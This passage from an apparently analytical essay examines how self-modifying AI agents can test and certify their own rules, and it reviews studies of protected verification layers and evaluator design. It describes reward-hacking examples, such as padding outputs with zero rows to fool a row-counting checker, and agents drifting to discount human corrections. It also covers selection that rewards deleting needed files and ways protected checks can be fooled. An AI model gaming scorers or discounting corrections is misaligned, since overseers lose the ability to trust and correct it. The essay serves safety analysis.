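A lesson that passes all sixteen falsification cases may still fail fairly often. If the sixteen are a random sample of such cases, the calculation used earlier for environments gives a 95% upper bound on its failure rate $p$:

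$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/16} \approx 0.17.$$

The acceptance rule's 5% limit applies to observed failures and does not guarantee the rate of future ones. The agent needs 59 cases without a failure to certify a failure rate below 5%.

Tang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a stricter acceptance rule, which uses confidence bounds instead of observed averages. Their bound is looser than the exact calculation. Even if the whole 5% error allowance went to this one check on a single lesson, the check would need 158 clean falsification cases. The experiments used sixteen cases and the simpler rule based on observed averages.

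Running each case several times gives a more precise result for that case but no information about cases outside the set. Tang and colleagues average the repeated runs of a case into one score, so sixteen cases run ten times each still count as sixteen cases.

Repeated testing can even make a harmless lesson look bad. Suppose the agent solves each falsification case 80% of the time, with or without the lesson. If each version runs once, independently, the score drops on a given case with probability $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. The chance of seeing no drop across sixteen cases is then only about 6%. More runs per case make exact ties rarer, and the default settings tolerate no drop, so even a tiny fall in the average counts as a failure. Tang and colleagues reduce this problem by giving both versions the same random seeds where the environment allows it. An agent without that option should allow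 for a small drop, or run a paired test on each case that appears to fail.

The bound of 17% also assumes a random sample, but the system picks the cases it rates as most risky. If its ratings are good, sixteen passes are stronger evidence than they would be from a random sample, because typical boundary cases will be easier. If the ratings don't account for one kind of fault, the passes provide almost no evidence about it.

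### Saving a failed rule by narrowing it

An agent can protect any rule from any failure by adding an exception. If "trust documents with 'final' in their names" fails in the sales department, the agent can add "except in sales". After the next failure it can add "or in documents from March", and so on, so the rule always has a perfect record on the cases it still covers.

Imre Lakatos, in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), accepted that scientists are often right to repair a theory after a failed prediction. He asked whether the repair makes new predictions and whether any of them come true. If it only removes the failure, it is *ad hoc*. For example, when Uranus strayed from its calculated path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. Their calculations indicated where to look, and in 1846 they found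 Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, astronomers used the same reasoning to predict a planet called Vulcan, but nobody ever found it.

Adding "except in sales" to the rule is ad hoc, because it only excludes the cases that went wrong. Suppose the agent instead finds that sales staff type file names by hand, and narrows the rule to departments where software adds "final" after two people have checked the file. The narrower rule implies that the original rule will fail in other departments where people type the names and succeed in those with the software. The agent can test both predictions in departments where it has never tried the rule.

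It is easy to find an exception that fits by accident. Suppose a rule fails on three of sixteen cases, purely at random, and the agent knows ten yes-or-no facts about each case, such as whether the file is large or the client is new. None of these has anything to do with the failures. Any one fact has the same value in all three failed cases with probability 1/4, if both values are equally common. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is

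$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{10} \approx 0.94.$$

The agent can nearly always find an irrelevant condition that excludes every failure and keeps about half of the successes. The narrowed rule then has no failures on the old cases, but it will fail on new cases as often as before. The chance that it succeeds on all of sixteen new cases within its narrower scope is only about 4%, since $(13/16)^{16} \approx 0.036$.

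### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a theory gets more support from data it predicted than from data its author already knew. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, compare two imaginary scientists. Penny Predictor forms a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator sees all the data before forming a theory to fit it. The order alone does not obviously matter, because the data and their logical relation to the theory are the same no matter when someone thinks of the theory.

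Hitchcock and Sober argue that the order of theory and data matters indirectly. Annie could have matched every random quirk in the data by adding enough adjustable parts to her theory. Penny could not have done this with data she hadn't seen, so her success is evidence that she did not overfit. If we knew that Annie had suitably limited the adjustable parts, her theory might deserve as much trust as Penny's.

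An agent that narrows a rule after a failure is in Annie's position, because it has fitted the rule to a case it had already seen. In principle it could correct for this by counting all the conditions it might have added, as the bounds for short descriptions do. But a language model that writes one exception has implicitly passed over many others, which nobody has listed. It is simpler to treat the narrowed rule as a new candidate, give it its own share of any error budget, and test it on cases that were not used to narrow it.

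Tang and colleagues partly follow this approach. Their system narrows a lesson only once, then rebuilds the case sets around the new precondition. The procedure can reuse cases that helped shape that precondition, although their proof requires fresh ones. The calendar lesson's result of no failures in sixteen cases is more convincing if most of those cases were new. The smaller transfer gain, 7.6% against 10.4%, is hard to interpret because the system measured the two figures on different transfer cases.

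Fresh cases can show that a narrowed rule works where it still applies, but not that it is worth keeping. If each of five repairs halves the rule's scope, it ends up covering about 3% of the cases it originally claimed. An agent should therefore record how often a rule applies as well as how much it improves the score when it does. A rule that adds eight points on one task in a thousand raises the agent's average score by less than a hundredth of a point, and reading the rule and its five exceptions before every task may lower the average by more than that.

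## When the agent also writes the tests

Suppose an accounts agent has adopted forty rules about spreadsheets. Most of the rules that later failed did so on very large files, so the agent now tests every new rule on one small file and one very large one. This habit is itself a rule learned from the forty earlier rules, so it may not generalise beyond them either. For example, testing on files of different sizes would never expose the fault in "trust documents with 'final' in their names", because that fault depends on who named the file.

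The agent can test its method of testing rules, but it needs a procedure for that, and it may have learned that procedure from past successes too. It also has less evidence at each level. Two thousand tasks might yield forty rules but only two methods of testing them. If all forty rules passed a test and then worked, the agent could conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 7% of similar rules that pass will fail. But it would have only two cases for judging whether the testing methods it learns are any good.

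### Is the regress vicious?

A sceptic can turn this into an argument that no self-written rule deserves trust:

1. An agent has good reason to keep a rule only if a trustworthy test supports it.
2. A learned test is itself a rule, so it is trustworthy only if another trustworthy test supports it.
3. The agent cannot complete an endless series of tests.
4. So it never has good reason to keep a rule.

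If the agent stops the series at any point, it relies on an unsupported test, but it learns nothing if it reasons in a circle. For example, it could rerun its file-size test on the rules it has already accepted, find that they all pass, and conclude that the test has a perfect record, even though a test that accepts every rule would have the same record.

The best reply rejects the second premise. An agent can use a test provisionally and let later events count against it. Some of these events don't depend on the agent's tests, such as a bank returning a payment or a client sending back a file. If a rule passes the test and then fails in use, that is evidence against both the rule and the test. Suppose 5% of the rules that pass a sound test later fail, while 40% of those that pass a test with a serious blind spot do. Each failure then multiplies the odds that the test has such a blind spot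 by eight, and each success multiplies them by about 0.63. Three failures among ten rules would raise those odds about twentyfold, without a separate test of the test.

A test that has worked so far may stop working, so this doesn't solve Hume's problem of induction. But the agent's ordinary rules already have that problem, and the regress doesn't make it worse as long as the agent keeps receiving outcomes it can't rewrite.

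However, outcomes only help correct the mistake of accepting a bad rule. The agent eventually discovers many of these mistakes because it uses the rules it accepts. It never uses the rules it rejects, so a test can keep rejecting good rules without the agent finding out.

The agent must also keep responding to the outcomes. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) call an agent *teachable* if it can still learn from corrections after any change to itself that its acceptance rule permits. They describe an agent that learns from task rewards and human corrections but gradually gives the corrections less weight. If each revision cut that weight by a fifth, only 11% would remain after ten revisions, while the agent's task scores might keep rising. An agent could also come to discount evidence from its environment, for example if it learned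 to dismiss returned files as the client's mistake. Wang and colleagues propose checking how strongly an agent responds to a batch of corrections. Their case is mostly theoretical, with a small synthetic study and no evidence from deployed systems, but the check would be easy to add to an acceptance test.

### Shared blind spots

An agent that writes its own boundary cases may repeat the oversight it made when it wrote the rule. Suppose it overlooks an important distinction in 20% of its rules. If someone else wrote the boundary cases, and independently overlooked the same distinction 20% of the time, only 4% of the rules would contain an oversight that the tests also missed. If the agent writes the cases and always repeats its oversight, the figure stays at 20%, and rerunning the tests doesn't reduce it. The figure for a real agent is probably between the two. Having another language model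 write the cases should help, but perhaps not much, because the two models may have learned the same assumptions.

One remedy is to vary cases mechanically. A program can change each recorded attribute of a task in turn, such as the client, the file size or the need for a summary, including those the agent thinks are irrelevant. With twenty yes-or-no attributes, this takes only twenty altered cases, while testing every combination would take about a million. The method works only for attributes that someone thought to record, and changing one at a time can miss a fault that depends on two together.

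Someone other than the agent can also measure the blind spot by writing twenty rules with known faults and counting how many the agent's tests catch. If the tests miss three, those three may have something in common, such as all concerning how people name files. The result is weak evidence about kinds of fault that the outsider also failed to imagine. Failures in real use can reveal those faults without anyone having to think of them first.

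### A scorer that the agent does not optimise

Even good boundary cases can't expose a rule that exploits the scoring if the same scorer marks them. A second scorer can. Let $\Delta V$ be a rule's true gain, and let $\Delta B_1$ and $\Delta B_2$ be the undeserved gains that it gets from the faults of two scorers. The measured gains are

$$\Delta S_1 = \Delta V + \Delta B_1, \qquad \Delta S_2 = \Delta V + \Delta B_2,$$

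and the difference between them is

$$\Delta S_1 - \Delta S_2 = \Delta B_1 - \Delta B_2.$$

The rule that fills in a failed calculation with the right number of rows of zeros gets full marks from a checker that counts rows. A second checker that compares the column totals with the ledger gives it no marks, and the difference between the scores reveals the fault. If the second checker looks only at column names and row counts, the scores don't differ and the fault stays hidden. Matching scores alone therefore can't show whether both checkers are right or share a fault.

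Iacob and colleagues evolved agents that write research papers, then had four automated reviewers judge the papers. The reviewers accepted 1%, 12%, 64% and 10% of the papers from an agent that had evolved under a fixed evaluator, and 5%, 40%, 86% and 31% of those from the best agent that had evolved alongside changing evaluators. Acceptance rates varied widely between reviewers, but all four accepted more of the second agent's papers, so that agent probably hadn't just exploited a quirk of one reviewer.

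The agent may still have exploited a preference that the four reviewers share. In the same set-up, language-model reviewers accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human-written ones. If an agent learned to write more in the style such reviewers favour, all four might accept more of its papers even if the research did not improve. The gains were also smaller on mathematical proofs, where Iacob and colleagues say the grader is harder to fool. The best evolved agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, against 4.07 for a hand-built system, but earned full marks less often (48.3% against 55.0%).

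Iacob and colleagues reduced the reviewers' bias by rewarding new reviewers for catching AI-written papers that the old ones had accepted, while still requiring accuracy on papers with known outcomes. This was possible because people had already noticed the bias and knew which papers a machine had written. The method can't correct a fault that the scorers share and nobody has noticed, so the second scorer should rely on a different kind of evidence, such as a ledger instead of another reader.

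The agent's ordinary acceptance rule also has to exclude the second scorer. Suppose the second scorer catches 90% of the rules that exploit the first. If the agent proposes fifty such rules and keeps those that pass both scorers, it will keep about five, and the second scorer won't be able to detect the exploit in any of them. It is safer to use the second scorer for occasional audits, ideally without returning the results to the part of the agent that writes rules.

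### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that relies on proofs instead of scores has a different problem with trusting itself, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). The problem arises when the agent tries to build a successor that reasons as it does.

Suppose the agent uses a formal theory $T$, which includes arithmetic. Let $\varphi_b$ be the statement that taking action $b$ will achieve the agent's goal, and let $\Box\varphi_b$ mean that $T$ proves $\varphi_b$. The agent takes an action only if it has such a proof, and the successor will follow the same policy. The agent then reasons as follows:

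1. The successor will meet situations that the agent can't foresee, so the agent can't check each of its actions in advance. It needs a general argument that they will be good.
2. The agent can prove that if the successor takes action $b$, then $\Box\varphi_b$ holds, because the successor acts only on proofs.
3. To conclude that the action will achieve the goal, the agent also needs $\Box\varphi_b \rightarrow \varphi_b$, which means that if $T$ proves the statement, the statement is true.
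4. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, $T$ can prove $\Box\varphi_b \rightarrow \varphi_b$ only if it can already prove $\varphi_b$.

So the agent can't use step 3 as a general principle. It can approve the actions for which $T$ already yields a proof, but it can't approve the successor just because the successor will act only on proofs.

Löb's theorem follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, and add $\neg\varphi$ to $T$ as an axiom. The enlarged theory then proves $\neg\Box\varphi$, which means that $T$ does not prove $\varphi$. But if $T$ doesn't prove $\varphi$, adding $\neg\varphi$ creates no contradiction, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory of this kind can do that. So $\neg\varphi$ contradicts $T$, and therefore $T$ proves $\varphi$.

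The agent can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker theory, since a strong theory can often prove that a weaker one is sound. But the successor would have to give its own successor a weaker theory still, so each generation would lose some reasoning power. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) reviews this problem and the opposite one, in which an agent trusts its successors too easily. For example, an agent that must press a button at some point may prove that a later version will press it, and so decide to wait. Every later version can reason in the same way, so none of them ever presses it.

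A Gödel machine would meet the obstacle if it tried to justify a rewrite by showing that the proofs the rewritten machine finds will be reliable. Most current self-improving agents avoid this obstacle because they accept changes based on scores.

### What logical induction offers

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues took a different approach in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and revises them as proofs arrive. They treat the probabilities as prices. If the algorithm gives a statement a probability of 0.7, a trader can pay 70 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if the statement is true. The algorithm meets their criterion if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if the algorithm kept pricing tickets at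 50 cents when 90% of the statements turned out to be true, a trader could make unlimited profits by buying them all, so the algorithm must raise its prices to meet the criterion.

Such a reasoner comes to trust its later beliefs. Loosely, for a statement $\varphi$ and a probability $p$,

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) \ge p\big) \gtrsim p.$$

If it learns that it will later be at least 90% confident in a statement, it should be about that confident now. It also becomes nearly certain that its theory yields no contradiction in proofs up to a given length, even an enormous one. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because high confidence is not proof.

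These guarantees describe long-run behaviour and set no date by which the beliefs become reliable. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use, and it produces beliefs without deciding which successor to build. More importantly for a self-improving agent, the traders' bets are settled by proof, which can't establish whether the next client will put headers at the bottom of a spreadsheet.

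Formal soundness and empirical generalisation are separate properties. A sound argument for "always create a summary file" might assume as an axiom that the downstream program ignores unexpected files. If a new version of that program crashes on them, the argument is still valid, but its axiom is false and the rule fails. Conversely, retrying a failed download may help on every network an agent will ever use, even though nobody can prove it. Removing the Löbian obstacle would let an agent trust its successor's deductions, but it wouldn't make either agent's assumptions about its clients more accurate.

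### Keeping part of the test out of reach

In practice, designers stop the regress by putting part of the test where the agent can't change it. Wu and colleagues use a *protected verification layer*, software that compares each candidate with the incumbent and can't be edited or bypassed by any candidate. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent write its own rules, but a separate program decides which ones persist. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent test and approve changes to its own weights, using tests it can't alter. *Survival is the Only Reward* (Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues, 2026) uses no judge and keeps behaviour that frees storage space on a computer.

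| System | What stays fixed | Who chose it | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | The scorer, access to test data, the statistical test and the error budget | The designers | The agent adopts changes that improve the wrong quantity |
| Tayebati and colleagues | The scorer, the acceptance thresholds and the store of recorded sessions | The researchers, though the sessions come from the agent's own work | Rules persist if their damage appears in no replayed session |
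| Fan and colleagues | The form of the tests, the reserved tasks and the signal that a task is complete | The researchers, who changed the tests between rounds | Changes that suit only this set-up look like general improvements |
| Dodgson and colleagues | The measure of freed storage | The researchers, who also state the goal in the prompt | Destructive behaviour enters the training data |

The guarantee from Wu and colleagues depends on the protected layer working as intended, and a small error there can lead the test to approve a harmful change. Suppose a candidate gains one point on each of nine tasks and loses twenty on the tenth. Its average change is −1.1 points. If the layer limits every difference to one point in either direction, perhaps to reduce noise, the average becomes +0.8, and with enough data the test will approve the change. People also misapply the test. Wu and colleagues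 no longer count two of their earlier results, on an image benchmark and a lunar-landing game, as certified improvements, because the published bounds did not support them.

### The Self-Healing Harness

When Tayebati and colleagues' agent fails, it writes a rule to prevent the failure. The external program then replays up to three recorded sessions with similar failures and up to two *protected* sessions, where the agent had done well on at least some measures. It keeps the rule if the relevant score rises by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions and no score falls by 0.05 or more in any replayed session.

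The program rejected 383 rules after such replays. Of these, 211 (55%) had repaired a failure but damaged something that previously worked. An agent that checked only the original failure would have kept all 211. This is good evidence that repairs often have side effects, but the exact share is uncertain because some scores may have fallen by chance. If each of the ten scores (five for each of two protected sessions) independently had a 5% chance of falling far enough by luck to cause a rejection, the program would reject about 40% of harmless rules. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often a second replay would have the same result.

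Replay was impossible on Terminal-Bench, so the program checked whether the failure became rarer over the next three sessions. This weaker check includes no protected sessions, and it rejected none of the rules in the four Terminal-Bench runs.

The scorer also made mistakes. During development, the language models that judged each step penalised the agent for consulting its stored rules, and they faulted such steps in 14% of a sample of their explanations. The researchers, working outside the loop, had to notice the problem and add instructions to the judges, after which the figure fell to 0.17%.

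Agents with the harness had higher average scores in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, although only two of the differences were statistically clear. The scores came from the benchmarks' own graders, not the judges that guided the agent, so the gains are unlikely to come only from exploiting those judges. But Tayebati and colleagues didn't test an agent that kept its rules without any check, so the comparison can't show how much the check contributed. In one combination, the agent with the harness started ahead but fell behind as its collection grew from 13 to 70 rules, even though each rule had passed the check individually. The harness also replays recorded failures with all the rules loaded, but those failures didn't cover the wider decline.

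### An agent that examines its own weights

Fan and colleagues studied a language model with 27 billion parameters that carries out household tasks in a text simulation. The agent works in "days" and spends the "nights" between them reading its records, writing changes to its weights and testing those changes. Each test runs the changed and unchanged agents on the same tasks with the same random seeds, and the agent is told to treat differences within two standard errors as noise. Before keeping a change, the agent must request one final comparison on 256 reserved tasks.

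The agent kept one change in four nights. It had noticed that many of its replies reached the 512-token limit before it chose an action, which wasted a step. It found a direction in its internal activity that separated short replies from cut-off ones, and strengthened that direction in one of the network's 1,184 tensors. On the reserved tasks, the share of wasted steps fell by 6.3 percentage points. On tasks the agent had not used on any night, it fell by 6.4 points, and the share of completed tasks rose from 41.6% to 45.2% (95% interval for the gain, 1.9 to 5.2 points).

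The reserved tasks also helped the agent reject a change. On the fourth night, its own tests suggested an improvement, though never beyond two standard errors. The final comparison showed no improvement, and the agent withdrew the change as probably overfitted. A smaller model with nine billion parameters changed its weights without requesting any tests. The surrounding software ran the final comparison anyway, and the change failed.

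This is careful evidence that an agent can find and confirm a real improvement, but the claim that it does so without human intervention is too strong. Fan and colleagues wrote the advice on how to test, and they changed the tests after the first night, when a typical comparison had covered only 16 tasks. From the second night, short comparisons had to cover at least 64 tasks, which roughly halves the standard error. The agent found its one successful change on the second night.

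The conditions for keeping a change are also looser than they look. The agent must clearly reduce the fault it set out to fix, and the share of completed tasks must not clearly fall. With a standard error of about two points, a measured fall of four points would not count as clear. An agent that kept several such changes could get steadily worse, like the medical software that Feng, Emerson and Simon warned about. The 512-token limit also applied throughout the evaluation, including in rooms the agent had never seen, so the change could be fitted to that limit. Only a test with a higher limit would show whether less deliberation still helps.

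### Selection by freed storage

Dodgson and colleagues let a small language model write and run programs in a network of simulated computers. Whenever a run freed storage space, they added its records to the model's next training set. They argue that the model cannot optimise a proxy under this setup, because more storage leaves room for more copies of the agent, which improves its chance of survival.

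The space is real within the simulation, but freed storage is only a proxy for survival or usefulness. An agent can free space by deleting files that someone needs. If it breaks the simulated computers, the researchers generate new ones, so the agent doesn't bear the full consequences. Dodgson and colleagues also acknowledge that when a strategy is selected, one that suits only the present environment looks the same as a robust one.

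Three lines of models were trained from the same starting point. The first learned from all earlier data, and the share of space it freed rose from 2.5% to 16.9% between its first and thirteenth generations. The second learned from its three most recent data sets and improved from 3.4% to 12.0%. The third learned from its three best data sets and improved from 4.5% to 13.9% by the eleventh generation, then fell back to 4.5%.

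Dodgson and colleagues attribute the collapse to choosing data by peak performance. That is plausible, but each method had only one line. All three lines used the same method for the first five generations, yet by the fifth their results already ranged from 6.7% to 13.4%, so chance clearly has a large effect. The first line's final model did pass one test under changed conditions, freeing 15.7% of the space on simulated Windows systems, compared with 3.6% for the untrained model.

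Environmental selection can also favour habits that nobody intended. In two of the lines, the models eventually failed on every first attempt at a program, although most of their code ran after repairs. Dodgson and colleagues think the models failed on purpose to get informative error messages. A simpler explanation is that the models may have learned to imitate the failures along with the repairs, because successful runs entered the training data whole, including any failed first attempts.

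### Improvements that a fixed tester rejects

Keeping the tester fixed prevents an agent from lowering the standard, but it also preserves the tester's mistakes. If a reference file contains a wrong total, the tester marks down every candidate that gets the sum right. Protected cases can also go out of date. An agent that learns to use the new tax form after 5 April will fail a recorded case from March if the replay uses today's date but expects the old form.

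Iacob and colleagues try to let the evaluator improve without drifting. Their system keeps the evaluator fixed between checkpoints in the search and considers replacing it only at those points. A new evaluator must do better than the old one on a fixed set of examples with known answers, judged by a cautious lower estimate of its accuracy. After a replacement, the system erases the old evaluator's scores. When the researchers kept those scores in a control experiment, a new evaluator hardly changed the ranking of the agents.

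Rescoring can add many evaluations, so each gap between checkpoints is twice as long as the last. On this schedule, rescoring everything at each checkpoint would add about 1,000 evaluations to a search of 1,000, compared with about 500,000 if the system could change evaluators after every evaluation. As Iacob and colleagues acknowledge, the fixed examples still limit the evaluator to what they can already measure, so an evaluator that recognised a new kind of quality might gain nothing from it.

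Someone outside the loop therefore needs to look for good changes that the tester rejected. One way is to run a small random sample of rejected changes in a sandbox and have people, or a scorer based on different evidence, examine the results. If they find a fault in the tester, they can correct it, much as Fan and colleagues enlarged their tests after the first night. Wu and colleagues require a separate argument that the corrected tester is valid, and the agent can't use a certificate from the old tester to authorise the correction. Rules the agent accepted earlier have certificates only from the old tester, so it should retest any that depended on the faulty part.
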